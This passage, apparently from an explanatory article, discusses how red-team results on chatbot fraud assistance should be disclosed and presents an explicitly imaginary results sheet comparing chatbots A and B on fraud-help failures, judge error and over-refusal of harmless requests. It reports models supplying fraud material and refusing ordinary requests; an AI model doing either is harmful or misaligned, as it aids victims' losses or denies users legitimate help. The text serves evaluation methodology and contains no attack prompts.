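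GAO did not release its prompts or techniques, and Brinsa thinks it was right not to. Withholding them is a bigger problem when organisers rank models than when they only claim that a flaw exists. A developer can search its own logs for the conversation that exposed the flaw, but it cannot check its rivals' results.

The organiser of the fraud test can make most of the calculation public without releasing any attacks. It can publish a file with one row for each conversation, giving the chatbot, the date, code numbers for the participant and the goal, and the investigators' marks. Anyone could then recalculate the failure rates and adjust for differences in participants' skill as attackers.

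That file would not show whether the marks were right. To check them, the organiser could hire an outside fraud expert to reread 200 random conversations with each chatbot, and publish how many marks the expert would change. The developers would get the full transcripts of their own chatbots as soon as marking finished. After the 90-day retest, the organiser could release the successful attacks that no longer worked on A, B or other popular chatbots.

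### A results sheet for chatbots A and B

The sheet below gives imaginary results for the fraud test. A failure is serious if the model gave complete material for a fraud that could cost a victim more than $10,000, moderate if it gave complete material for a smaller fraud, and minor if it gave partial but useful help. The intervals account for repeated attempts by the same people and on the same goals.

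A failed about half as often as B, but the results do not support the registered claim, because A also had to refuse at most two percentage points more of the harmless requests than B, and it refused three points more. That difference could be due to chance, but the organiser set the limit beforehand and should not waive it after seeing the results.

A's developer could still truthfully advertise half as many failures, and B's could advertise fewer serious ones. The organiser should put its own summary at the top of the sheet, before either company writes one:

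> In this test, A helped with fraud less often than B but refused harmless requests more often. The results do not support the registered claim that A does better.

| Entry | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered claim | A's failure rate is at least five points lower than B's, the interval for the gap excludes zero, and A's over-refusal is at most two points higher. Not supported | Same | That the organiser can pick whichever result looks best |
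| Version and settings, 1–14 March | A-4, build of 20 February; standard paid plan; automatic reasoning; web search on | B Pro, no version number given; standard paid plan; reasoning off; no web search | That the result covers every product with the same name |
| Attempts | 1,500 conversations: 300 goals, five times each, by 60 people | Same | That the test covered 1,500 different frauds |
| Failures | 92 of 1,488 complete conversations (6.2%) | 179 of 1,470 (12.2%) | That the percentages are shares of messages or goals |
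| Failures by severity | 31 serious, 39 moderate, 22 minor | 28 serious, 74 moderate, 77 minor | That half as many failures means half as much harm |
| 95% intervals | 4.0–8.4% | 9.1–15.3%; the gap is 3.1–8.9 points | That another test would find a gap of exactly six points |
| Goals with different outcomes across the five tries | 41 of 300 | 68 of 300 | That one refusal means the chatbot will always refuse |
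| Judge error | Investigators caught 88 of 100 planted failures and disagreed on 3.1% of conversations | 90 of 100; 3.4% | That much more lenient marking of A explains the gap |
| Over-refusal | 17 of 300 harmless requests (5.7%) | 8 of 300 (2.7%) | That A is simply better at recognising fraud |
| Exclusions | 12 conversations, cut off twice | 30 conversations, missing because of an outage | That the exclusions created the gap; if all 12 of A's had failed and none of B's had, it would still be 5.0 points |
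| Funding | $180,000 from a consumer charity; nothing from either developer | Same | That a developer paid for the test |
| Who saw results early | The developer, from 1 to 11 April: the draft and its own transcripts | Same | That one company had longer to object or prepare its publicity |
| Developer's reply | "We have relaxed the filter that blocked harmless requests." Not yet tested | "Reasoning is now on by default." Not yet tested | That the organiser has confirmed the improvements |
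| Recurring flaws repaired by 1 May | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | That the original attacks all still work |
| Retest date | 30 June, with new wordings | Same | That the repairs will last and the scores will stay current |
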